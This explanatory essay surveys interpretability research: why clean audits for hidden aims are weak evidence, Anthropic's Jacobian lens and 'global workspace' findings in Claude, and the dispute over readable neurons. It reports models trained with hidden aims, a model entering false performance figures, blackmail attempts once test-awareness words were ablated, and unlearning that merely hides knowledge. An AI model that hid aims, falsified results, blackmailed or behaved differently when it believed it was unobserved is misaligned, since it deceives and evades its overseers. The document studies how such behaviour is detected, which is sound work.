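The more likely an audit is to detect a problem, the more reassuring it is when it finds none. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a hidden aim, and an audit detects such aims 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden aim falls only to (0.1 × 0.85)/(0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9), or 8.6%. If the audit instead detected such aims 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

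The 10% is invented, but 15% is the best result auditors achieved with a verbalizer and no training data. Repeated audits would help if each had an independent chance of success, but much less if they all failed for the same reason, such as reading a layer where the aim doesn't show.

Verbalizers also require a lot of computation. They write hundreds of tokens about every token they examine, so it is impractical to use them on all of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and auditors have to choose where to look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that models may hold information they cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a secretly planted behaviour. A verbalizer might miss this information even if auditors look in the right place. Anthropic has used a different tool, the Jacobian lens, to study which thoughts Claude can report.

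*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the AI evaluators are mostly from the same family as the model they evaluate. If they share its assumptions, they may agree with one another and all be wrong.

Critics also doubt that existing tools examine the right thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies' safety efforts, compared Mythos Preview's good results to high marks on imperial China's civil service exams, where essays on Confucian ethics mainly showed that a candidate could predict what the examiner wanted. He said that interpretability could not yet decode a model's preferences "at even the thermostat level". Mowshowitz quotes this in *Claude Mythos*, along with an exchange between Nate Soares, another critic, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee. Soares objected that Anthropic had trained away warning signs and then called the model aligned.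 Thomas rejected the view that today's alignment is meaningless, but agreed that this level of assurance would not be enough for a superintelligent system.

Yudkowsky is right that the audits have not revealed what Mythos Preview ultimately wants, if it wants anything. But an audit can catch a particular problem without fully reading a model's preferences, as the Russian answers show. Mowshowitz's middle position fits the evidence better. He thinks a model this capable would find it very hard to hide a severe problem across so many different tests, but that a dangerous model would pass them with fairly simple strategies if it happened to learn those strategies during training and nobody noticed.

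A clean audit of Claude is therefore decent evidence against a problem that shows up often in situations the auditors thought to create, but much weaker evidence against a rare one. Nobody knows the detection rate for aims that arise by accident, because every measured rate comes from aims that researchers planted. Even for planted aims, detection depended heavily on how they were planted. The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests found 87% of the behaviours in one group of models that had learned them from documents. Its advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared on the models that had learned them from conversations and had the strongest training against confessing.

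## Anthropic's claim to have found the thoughts Claude can report

Activation verbalizers describe a model's activations in full sentences, but those sentences sometimes include made-up details. In July 2026, Anthropic published a simpler method that turns an activation into a ranked list of single words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied it to Claude and concluded that Claude has a small set of internal patterns that it can report, control and reason with, and that most of its processing happens outside this set. This is a claim about how the whole model is organised, unlike circuit tracing, which explains one prompt at a time.

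The idea of a workspace comes from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain contains many specialised systems that work in parallel and largely in isolation on tasks such as recognising faces or keeping the body upright. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace and becomes available to all the systems. A person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and use it for any task. The rest of the brain's processing happens without the person's awareness. For example, someone reading this sentence can say what it is about, but not how their brain recognised the letters.

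### How the Jacobian lens works

The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures which words a model would become more likely to output, now or later, if an activation changed slightly. Let h_l be the residual stream after layer l at one position in a text, and let h_final be the stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. A small change δ in h_l changes h_final by about (∂h_final/∂h_l)δ. The part in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in h_l affects each number in h_final.

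The Jacobian varies between prompts, because later layers use the same information in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts:

J_l = E[∂h_final/∂h_l]

To read an activation, Anthropic's researchers multiply it by J_l and run the result through the model's usual last step, which gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

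Suppose that the stream contains only two numbers and the vocabulary only three words. In the model's last step, the score for "spider" is the first number, the score for "eight" is the second, and the score for "silk" is the second with its sign reversed. Partway through, the model represents a spider as (0, 4). Raising that second number by one has a different effect on the final stream in each prompt:

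| What the prompt asks for | Effect on first final number | Effect on second final number |
|---|---|---|
| The animal's name | 1 | 0 |
| How many legs it has | 0 | 1 |
| What it spins | 0.5 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 |

With the average Jacobian, (0, 4) becomes (2, 0), so "spider" scores 2 and the other words score 0. With the Jacobian from the question about legs alone, it becomes (0, 4), and the top word is "eight", which is the answer the model is about to give rather than the concept it used to get there. Averaging cancels the effects of how the model uses the concept in each prompt and leaves its general tendency to say "spider".

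An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's last step directly to the earlier activation. It would also read (0, 4) as "eight", because it treats the numbers as meaning the same thing in every layer. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the research, compares the two methods on Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model with 34 layers. Given the words "the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens at first produced continuations such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appeared only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24.

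Each token has its own pattern at each layer, and there are more tokens than numbers in the stream, so there are many ways to write any activation as a mixture of token patterns. Gurnee and colleagues count only the part of an activation that they can rebuild from a few patterns, usually 25 at most, and call the set of all such mixtures the J-space. In the layers they studied, it never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. Its patterns are spread across the same numbers as everything else, so the J-space is not a separate tenth of the network.

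The researchers can also edit the J-space. To swap "spider" and "ant", they measure how much of each pattern an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Reporting and controlling a thought

Gurnee and colleagues tested for five properties that a workspace should have, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first is that the model can report what the workspace contains. They asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped this for "Rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. The result is not very surprising, because the lens picks out patterns by their effect on the model's output.

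The second property is deliberate control. The researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence correctly, and the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". When they told it to ignore a topic, the topic appeared less often than when they told it to concentrate on it, but more often than when they hadn't mentioned it. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it anyway.

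Some of this apparent control may be just a reaction to the prompt, since mentioning a topic could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. A mental arithmetic task avoids this problem. Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, and the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", neither of which was in the prompt.

### Reasoning with a thought and reusing it

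The evidence for the third property, internal reasoning, is stronger. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first. The lens showed "spider", and swapping it for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

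Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the animal swap changed the answer directly, because the "spider" pattern contained a little of "eight", both swaps should have worked in the same layers.

A swap also changed a rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude planned to end the next line with "fight", and wrote "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", it wrote "the morning light". This is only one couplet, but in it the planned rhyme affected the word before it, an effect that Hanna and Ameisen had trouble finding in smaller models.

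These experiments show that the J-space matters, but not that it matters more than the rest of the activations. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues located concepts without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that mentioned or implied them. They then split each result into a J-space part, which held only about 6% to 15% of the variation, and a remainder. They swapped each part separately, and also swapped the remainder while preventing the J-space from changing in response:

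| Share of swaps that worked | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item, such as a sport | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answering a two-step question | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The second row is more informative. The lens selects patterns that make a model say particular words, so the J-space part has an advantage when the task is to say the swapped word itself. The two-step questions instead required the model to use the swapped concept to find a different word.

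The fourth property is that many processes can use the same information. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, similar swaps made the intended answer the most likely one in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers, and most failures came where the lens had barely detected the original concept. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may store them in patterns that the lens does not match.

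### What Claude can do without the J-space

The last property is selectivity, meaning that routine processing should not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". Claude then said the passages were in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passages, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

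Line breaks gave a similar result. To keep lines of text to an even width, a model has to track how many characters it has written, but the lens showed no numbers while Claude did this. When the researchers asked about the length of a line, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but had no effect on where Claude broke its lines.

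The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly, by removing the ten strongest token patterns at every position, other than patterns for words the model was about to say. Even when they did this across many layers, Claude did about as well as before at multiple-choice exams, judging whether a text was positive, and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and its summaries, translations, sonnets and answers to trivia questions became worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate steps in the J-space.

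Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that do not involve the J-space. Yet Claude did much worse on trivia questions without the J-space, though many of them require little more than recalling simple facts. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they cannot tell in advance whether a task will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic if the model can do it without the J-space, but then no experiment could contradict the claim that automatic tasks don't need it.

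### Training Claude on what it would say

The workspace account also led to a riskier prediction. If Claude reasons with patterns for words it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers collected partly finished tasks from Haiku 4.5, cut each one off at a random point, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reply with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. They then deleted the principles and trained the model to give the same reply without them. They trained it only on these replies, not on continuing the task.

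They then tested the model without any interruptions. In one test, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted a fake one, and the model had to summarise the agent's progress. In the other, the model played a professional with secret instructions to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks so that clients would pay more. An AI grader scored the answers from 0 for open honesty to 1 for clear deception. As a check, the researchers ablated the patterns for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training, such as "ethical" and "honestly":

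| Average score | Original model | Trained model | Original, words ablated | Trained, words ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The prediction was correct in both tests, but the ablation clearly supports the proposed mechanism only in the first, where it removed most of the improvement. In the second, the ablation also made the original model more deceptive. With the words ablated in both models, the trained model still scored 0.25 lower than the original, compared with 0.33 lower without the ablation, so about three-quarters of the improvement did not depend on the ablated patterns.

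Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who reviewed the research at Anthropic's request, liked this experiment but did not consider it much evidence for the main claims. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, he writes that other theories about how language models work could have inspired it. For instance, writing thousands of honest reflections might strengthen an honest character, much as insecure code strengthened a villainous one in GPT-4o. Researchers could test this by training a second model on the same reflections without the unfinished tasks. If it became just as honest, the workspace would not be needed to explain the improvement.

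### The comparison with the brain

Anthropic also asked Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". In their view, a conscious machine must be able to make information available for flexible use and to monitor itself. They think the J-space meets the first requirement and shows early signs of the second. One sign is that when researchers told Claude not to think about something, the word "damn" appeared in the J-space in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before Claude had been trained as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious, because the instruction itself, rather than Claude's failure to follow it, may have caused the word to appear.

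Dehaene and Naccache also suggested tests based on experiments with people. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly, so a person either sees a very faint image or does not. To test for something similar in Claude, Gurnee and colleagues gave it blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model onward, the activations switched sharply from one country to the other. The theory predicts this, although a network could also settle on one interpretation without having a workspace.

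The result of another test is harder to explain in a simpler way. Claude read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it, and then had to name the concept or something else of the same kind. Ablating the concept's pattern in the earlier layers of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name it, but made Claude about five times as likely to name it when asked for something else. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the prefrontal cortex suppresses an automatic response.

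They also list important differences. The brain sustains its workspace with loops of activity, whereas information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction. Claude can loop only by reading its own output. It also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. The J-space is closer in size to human working memory, which holds three or four items, than it first seemed. It has about 25 active patterns, but many of them overlap in meaning. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

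A model may also be able to report a thought but not the process that produced it. Dehaene and Naccache mention Claude's false account of how it adds numbers, and compare it to the wrong explanations people confidently give for their own choices. They suspect the J-space has this limitation too, but say nobody has documented it well enough.

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, are less convinced. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they accept that Claude has some patterns it can report and use flexibly, but they don't think the evidence yet shows that these belong to a single system. The lens selects patterns that strongly affect later output, so their shared influence may only reflect how they were selected, and each could work through a different mechanism. It would help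 to know how information gets into the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues have not explained. Butlin and colleagues also distinguish having access to information from having experiences, and remain very uncertain whether language models have experiences, a question on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

### Tests on open models

Outsiders can check much of this work because Anthropic released its code. The public collection *Jacobian Lens* provides ready-made lenses for open models. Nanda and two junior researchers reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts to compute the average. Nanda is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives imperfect access to it.

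Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases. Nanda's group also found that tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared when the model read an ambiguous sentence, and that suppressing them made the model worse at working out the context. This preliminary result suggests that what the lens can find depends on which tokens a model has.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports the opposite result for a much older and smaller OpenAI model. In all 11 layers tested, the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did, and using 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. Gurnee and colleagues also found their lens worse at predicting a model's output, which it isn't designed to do, so this comparison is weaker evidence against the lens than it may seem. But the paper also reports that the lens lost "even on the task its own theory says it should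 win". GPT-2 may be too small to have a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large models and do not know whether small ones have one.

### Using the lens to find hidden aims

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to secretly please reward models. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared for a normal version of the model. Nanda was very impressed, since finding this aim had taken many researchers a while, but he warned that such training may make a model think about its planted aim all the time. An aim that arose by accident might be harder to see.

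In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the word "manipulation" appeared as the model typed false performance figures into a file. The researchers also ran a test that gave Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail someone. It made no attempts at first, but after they ablated words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Nanda trusts this result less, because the ablation may simply have stopped the model from writing that the situation was a test, which would affect what it did next.

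He expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations that investigators then check in other ways. A comment on his review describes a test of whether the lens could detect when a model was secretly following hints. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on word counts. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

Some of the lens's weaknesses come from its design. It can only name concepts that fit into one token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, either because those layers hold nothing the model could report yet or because the lens can't read what they hold. Some readings in later layers make no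 sense either. Even a clear reading doesn't explain how the model arrived at a concept, which is what circuit tracing tries to explain.

Gurnee and colleagues do not think that monitoring the J-space would be enough to make a model safe. If a kind of misbehaviour had become routine through training, Claude might do it without using the J-space, just as it kept writing Spanish after the swap.

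## A dispute over whether single neurons can be read

Circuit tracing replaces a model's neurons with features, and the Jacobian lens reads the residual stream. Researchers built tools like these partly because they had concluded that most single neurons had no meaning a person could name. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion was wrong and that people can now understand most neurons directly. He was rejecting evidence he had helped produce.

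### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The most famous piece of that evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied. One of its neurons responded strongly to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. They could make sense of almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer.

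According to the superposition hypothesis, single neurons respond to unrelated things because a model has too few neurons to give each thing its own. Unrelated things could share a neuron without interfering as long as they rarely appeared together. The combinations would be more or less arbitrary, so a neuron that responds to cats and cars could just as well have responded to cats and teapots. In 2020 Cammarata, Chris Olah and others published what looked like a direct observation of such sharing, a feature for cars that seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs.

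Neurons in language models also seemed hard to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater had no hypothesis about it. The same year, in a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, researchers had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 and checked how well each description predicted when the neuron was active. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. Sparse autoencoders then became the usual way to look for meaning inside a model.

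But a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose two neurons store two features, one as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). There are enough neurons for both features, and the patterns don't overlap, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Yet each neuron responds to both features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that information was spread across neurons in AlexNet, another old image classifier. The directions along which AlexNet's activations varied most explained the network more completely than its neurons did, and were easier to understand.

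### The cat and the car again

Early researchers often studied a neuron by having an algorithm construct an image that activated it as strongly as possible. These images could be misleading, according to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report in the Chinese technology press. InceptionV1's training data contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur could appear in the image constructed for a neuron that didn't represent animals.

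Cammarata made the algorithm stay closer to how real photographs activate the network. He also looked at what suppressed each neuron most. He concluded that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a sharp V shape. Flames, fox faces and the jets of water from a fireboat also activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

Cammarata also reinterpreted the example of the car and the dogs. The supposed dog neurons respond to things that are symmetrical and face the camera, as 雷峰网 explains. If a car feature were stored across them, neurons in later layers would have to recover it from that particular combination, and he says none do. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the structure that superposition requires.

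Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's unreadable last layer to its outdated design. He trained a newer kind of image network, ConvNeXt, on the same data with a similar number of weights. In ConvNeXt, each layer adds to a running total, as in a transformer. Between 99% and 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found the neurons readable at every size. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific kinds.

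He also tried to force the problem to appear by cutting one of InceptionV1's early layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If a network mixes unrelated things when it runs short of neurons, each of those ten should have responded to several unrelated things. Instead, each covered a broader range of related shapes. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

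This is good evidence against the simplest version of the superposition hypothesis, but it may have been an easy case. Superposition should mainly affect things that rarely appear together, and an early layer detects curves and edges, which appear in almost every photograph. A language model that has to store thousands of obscure names would be a harder test.

### How a neuron branches

Cammarata offers an alternative explanation he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new uses during training that develop from its earlier ones. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The middle step explains why the other two share a neuron, but someone who saw only those two would think the neuron was polysemantic.

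This explanation risks being too easy to apply. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that starts by responding to yellow rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to broccoli, by way of other yellow things, round things and a dog in a field of flowers. With that many steps, a person could connect almost any two things, so the explanation has trouble meeting Deutsch's requirement that a good explanation be hard to vary.

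Following a neuron through training reduces this danger. If neurons grow by branching, earlier copies of the model should respond to "diy" before they respond to "do it yourself", while arbitrary mixing gives no reason to expect a middle step. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least readable neurons he could find in InceptionV1, but he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

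### What the 90% counts

Cammarata's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. Nobody yet understands the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.

A pole is one of the two signs that a neuron's output can have. A neuron in Qwen's models computes two weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, a gate *g* and a second sum *u*, and outputs

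a = u × g/(1 + e^−g).

If *g* is strongly negative, the gate is closed and the output is close to zero. For example, the output is −0.07 when *g* is −5 and *u* is 2. If *g* is 3, the gate is open, and the output is 5.7 when *u* is 2 and −5.7 when *u* is −2. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed list of numbers, *w*, to the stream. A negative output adds the opposite of what a positive one adds, and it may serve a different purpose. It therefore makes sense to count poles separately, but a neuron with two unrelated functions, one for each sign, then counts as two clean poles.

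Cammarata gives other reasons not to take the number too literally. The number depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. The number also depends on what the researcher counts as one thing, since similar idioms in two languages could count as one or two.

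The auditing tool also made mistakes. Some apparently unrelated jobs of the *Titanic* neuron were cases where the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. In the small samples Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of the poles were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. He doesn't think a single score is very important, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

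DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) notes that the studies behind the 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 used different models, tools and standards. The gap between the figures therefore does not show that understanding has grown fiftyfold. The article also describes a test of 200 randomly chosen neurons, which is more informative than either percentage. AI agents used descriptions of the neurons to write new texts that should activate them and texts of similar meaning that should not. Among the descriptions that the researchers could properly evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. If there were equal numbers of each, the descriptions were right about 82% of the time.

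### Testing the descriptions

Other researchers had returned to neurons before Cammarata did. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reported that neurons could describe a model's processing with as few active parts as sparse autoencoders could, and traced circuits through the neurons themselves. In November, Cammarata and four others at Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), of the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The neurons in each layer of such a model form groups called experts, and a router picks a few groups for each token.

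The researchers began by removing weak activations. In each layer, they kept only the 320 most active neurons for each token, out of 4,096 in total across the chosen experts. Setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

If the loss was originally 2.0, it would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability. Tigges and colleagues call the effect modest, which is fair given how much they removed. But small differences in loss can be important. Under the invented scaling law from earlier, a model with a loss of 2.06 would have used only about half as much computing power in training as one with a loss of 2.0.

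The result shows that a small share of the activations accounts for most of the effect, but not that anyone can understand those activations, since a neuron could be active rarely and still respond to many unrelated things. To examine this, the researchers traced what drove each neuron and what used its output, then grouped the cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

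AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. In the first test, another model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text is an easy comparison. Someone who knows only that a neuron has something to do with American places could tell a passage about Colorado from a recipe or a piece of code, but not from a passage about Utah. The score is also a poor guide to how reliable the description would be as an alarm. Suppose the neuron fires in 100 out of a million passages, and the predictions are 95% accurate whether or not the neuron fires. The predictions would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag about 50,000.

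A randomised network might also do well on this test, as Heap and colleagues' random models did on a similar one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing a model with randomised copies, which would show how much of the 95% depends on what the model learned.

The second test is more demanding. A model estimated how active the neuron would be at each token, using only the description. Switching off the neuron makes the language model's predictions worse, and the researchers measured how much of this damage the estimated activations could repair. In passages where the neuron was strongly active, the estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage. To illustrate with invented numbers, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was repairable, the estimates would repair about 0.006.

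This shows that a description can capture both the subject of the texts that activate a neuron and much of what the neuron contributes. But the result covers only strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. It also doesn't show what would happen if descriptions replaced all the neurons at once, when small errors in one layer would affect the next, as they did in Anthropic's transcoder.

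In the third test, AI agents used the descriptions to write new texts, some of which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These successful held-out predictions would be hard to make from a badly wrong description. They show that an agent can identify one thing that makes a neuron fire very strongly, but the neuron could have other uses that the description leaves out.

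### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas most earlier studies examined what makes neurons fire. Shone and Dunlap did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and published it two weeks after the Goodfire study.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, pushes the model towards "John" when its activation is negative. This happens on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the writer of the fourth Gospel, which have only the name in common. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention the name, and a researcher who looked only at positive activations would have missed the pattern.

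Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read what neurons add. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes neurons in different layers easier to compare and weakens an old objection that each layer uses its own code.

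Facts were spread across many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still understand what they contributed.

The 1% figure is good evidence that a neuron's output is usually coherent, but it doesn't show that the neuron has only one function. The "John" neuron is used for two quite different subjects, and counts as coherent because the same name is useful for both. The lens may also have missed concepts that don't fit into one token.

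Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety in a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by what activated each one and what it added, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than trained classifiers, as Google DeepMind had found with autoencoder features. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

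The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. In another experiment, Shone and Dunlap tested methods of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped to show how. This could matter to a company deciding whether to release a model's weights, because others may be able to recover the hidden knowledge.

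### More neurons in larger models

At the end of November, a group posting as inneratom-ai repeated Goodfire's first test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). They allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons it had to keep for each token, rather than removing a fixed share of the neurons.

In all four families of ordinary models, which don't use experts, the necessary share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose steeply:

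| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed for each token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma model uses 286,000 neurons for one token, and reading their labels at one second each would take a person about 79 hours.

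The post's title overstates its evidence. Cammarata argued that neurons are readable, and inneratom-ai measured how many a model needs, so both could be right. The comparison may also slightly exaggerate the increase, because larger models start with a lower loss, which makes an allowance of 2.9% smaller in absolute terms. Circuit tracing through neurons also suggests that explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions.

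Goodfire left alone Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which is active for every token. When inneratom-ai included this expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8% in the original calculation. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12%.

The second finding is that an expert's neurons can look specialised just because the router always sends that expert similar tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai used a standard algorithm instead of the router to group the tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent clarity therefore came from how the tokens were grouped. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this test on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the criticism may not apply to it. It also plans to test the claim that 90%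 of neuron poles have one main function.

### Where superposition may remain

Even if neurons are mostly readable, superposition could occur elsewhere in a model, and it almost certainly does at the start of the residual stream. The larger gpt-oss model represents each of its 201,088 tokens as a pattern of 2,880 numbers. At most 2,880 such patterns can be completely separate from one another, so the tokens' patterns have to overlap.

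The patterns needn't overlap by much. Two random patterns of *n* numbers typically overlap by about 1/√*n*, which is less than 2% when *n* is 2,880. But the interference grows as more patterns are present at once. With 100 random patterns of equal strength, a reading of any one would typically be off by about √(100/2,880), or 19%.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that models near their full capacity use this kind of compression in the stream but not in their neurons. She argues that the stream needs it much more, that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. She also cites a Goodfire method for dividing a model's weights into components, which identified fewer working components in the layers' neurons than there are neurons.

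This is probably the best reading of the current evidence, but the matter isn't settled. Goodfire and Anthropic's fellows have made it hard to maintain that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures, at least when they are strongly active. Nobody has shown the same for weak activations. Many researchers also still assume that neurons are in superposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), an Anthropic study from two months before Cammarata's essay, assumes this too.

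### If every neuron had a correct label

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports two sharp responses to the essay. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who had defended interpretability against its critics, said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

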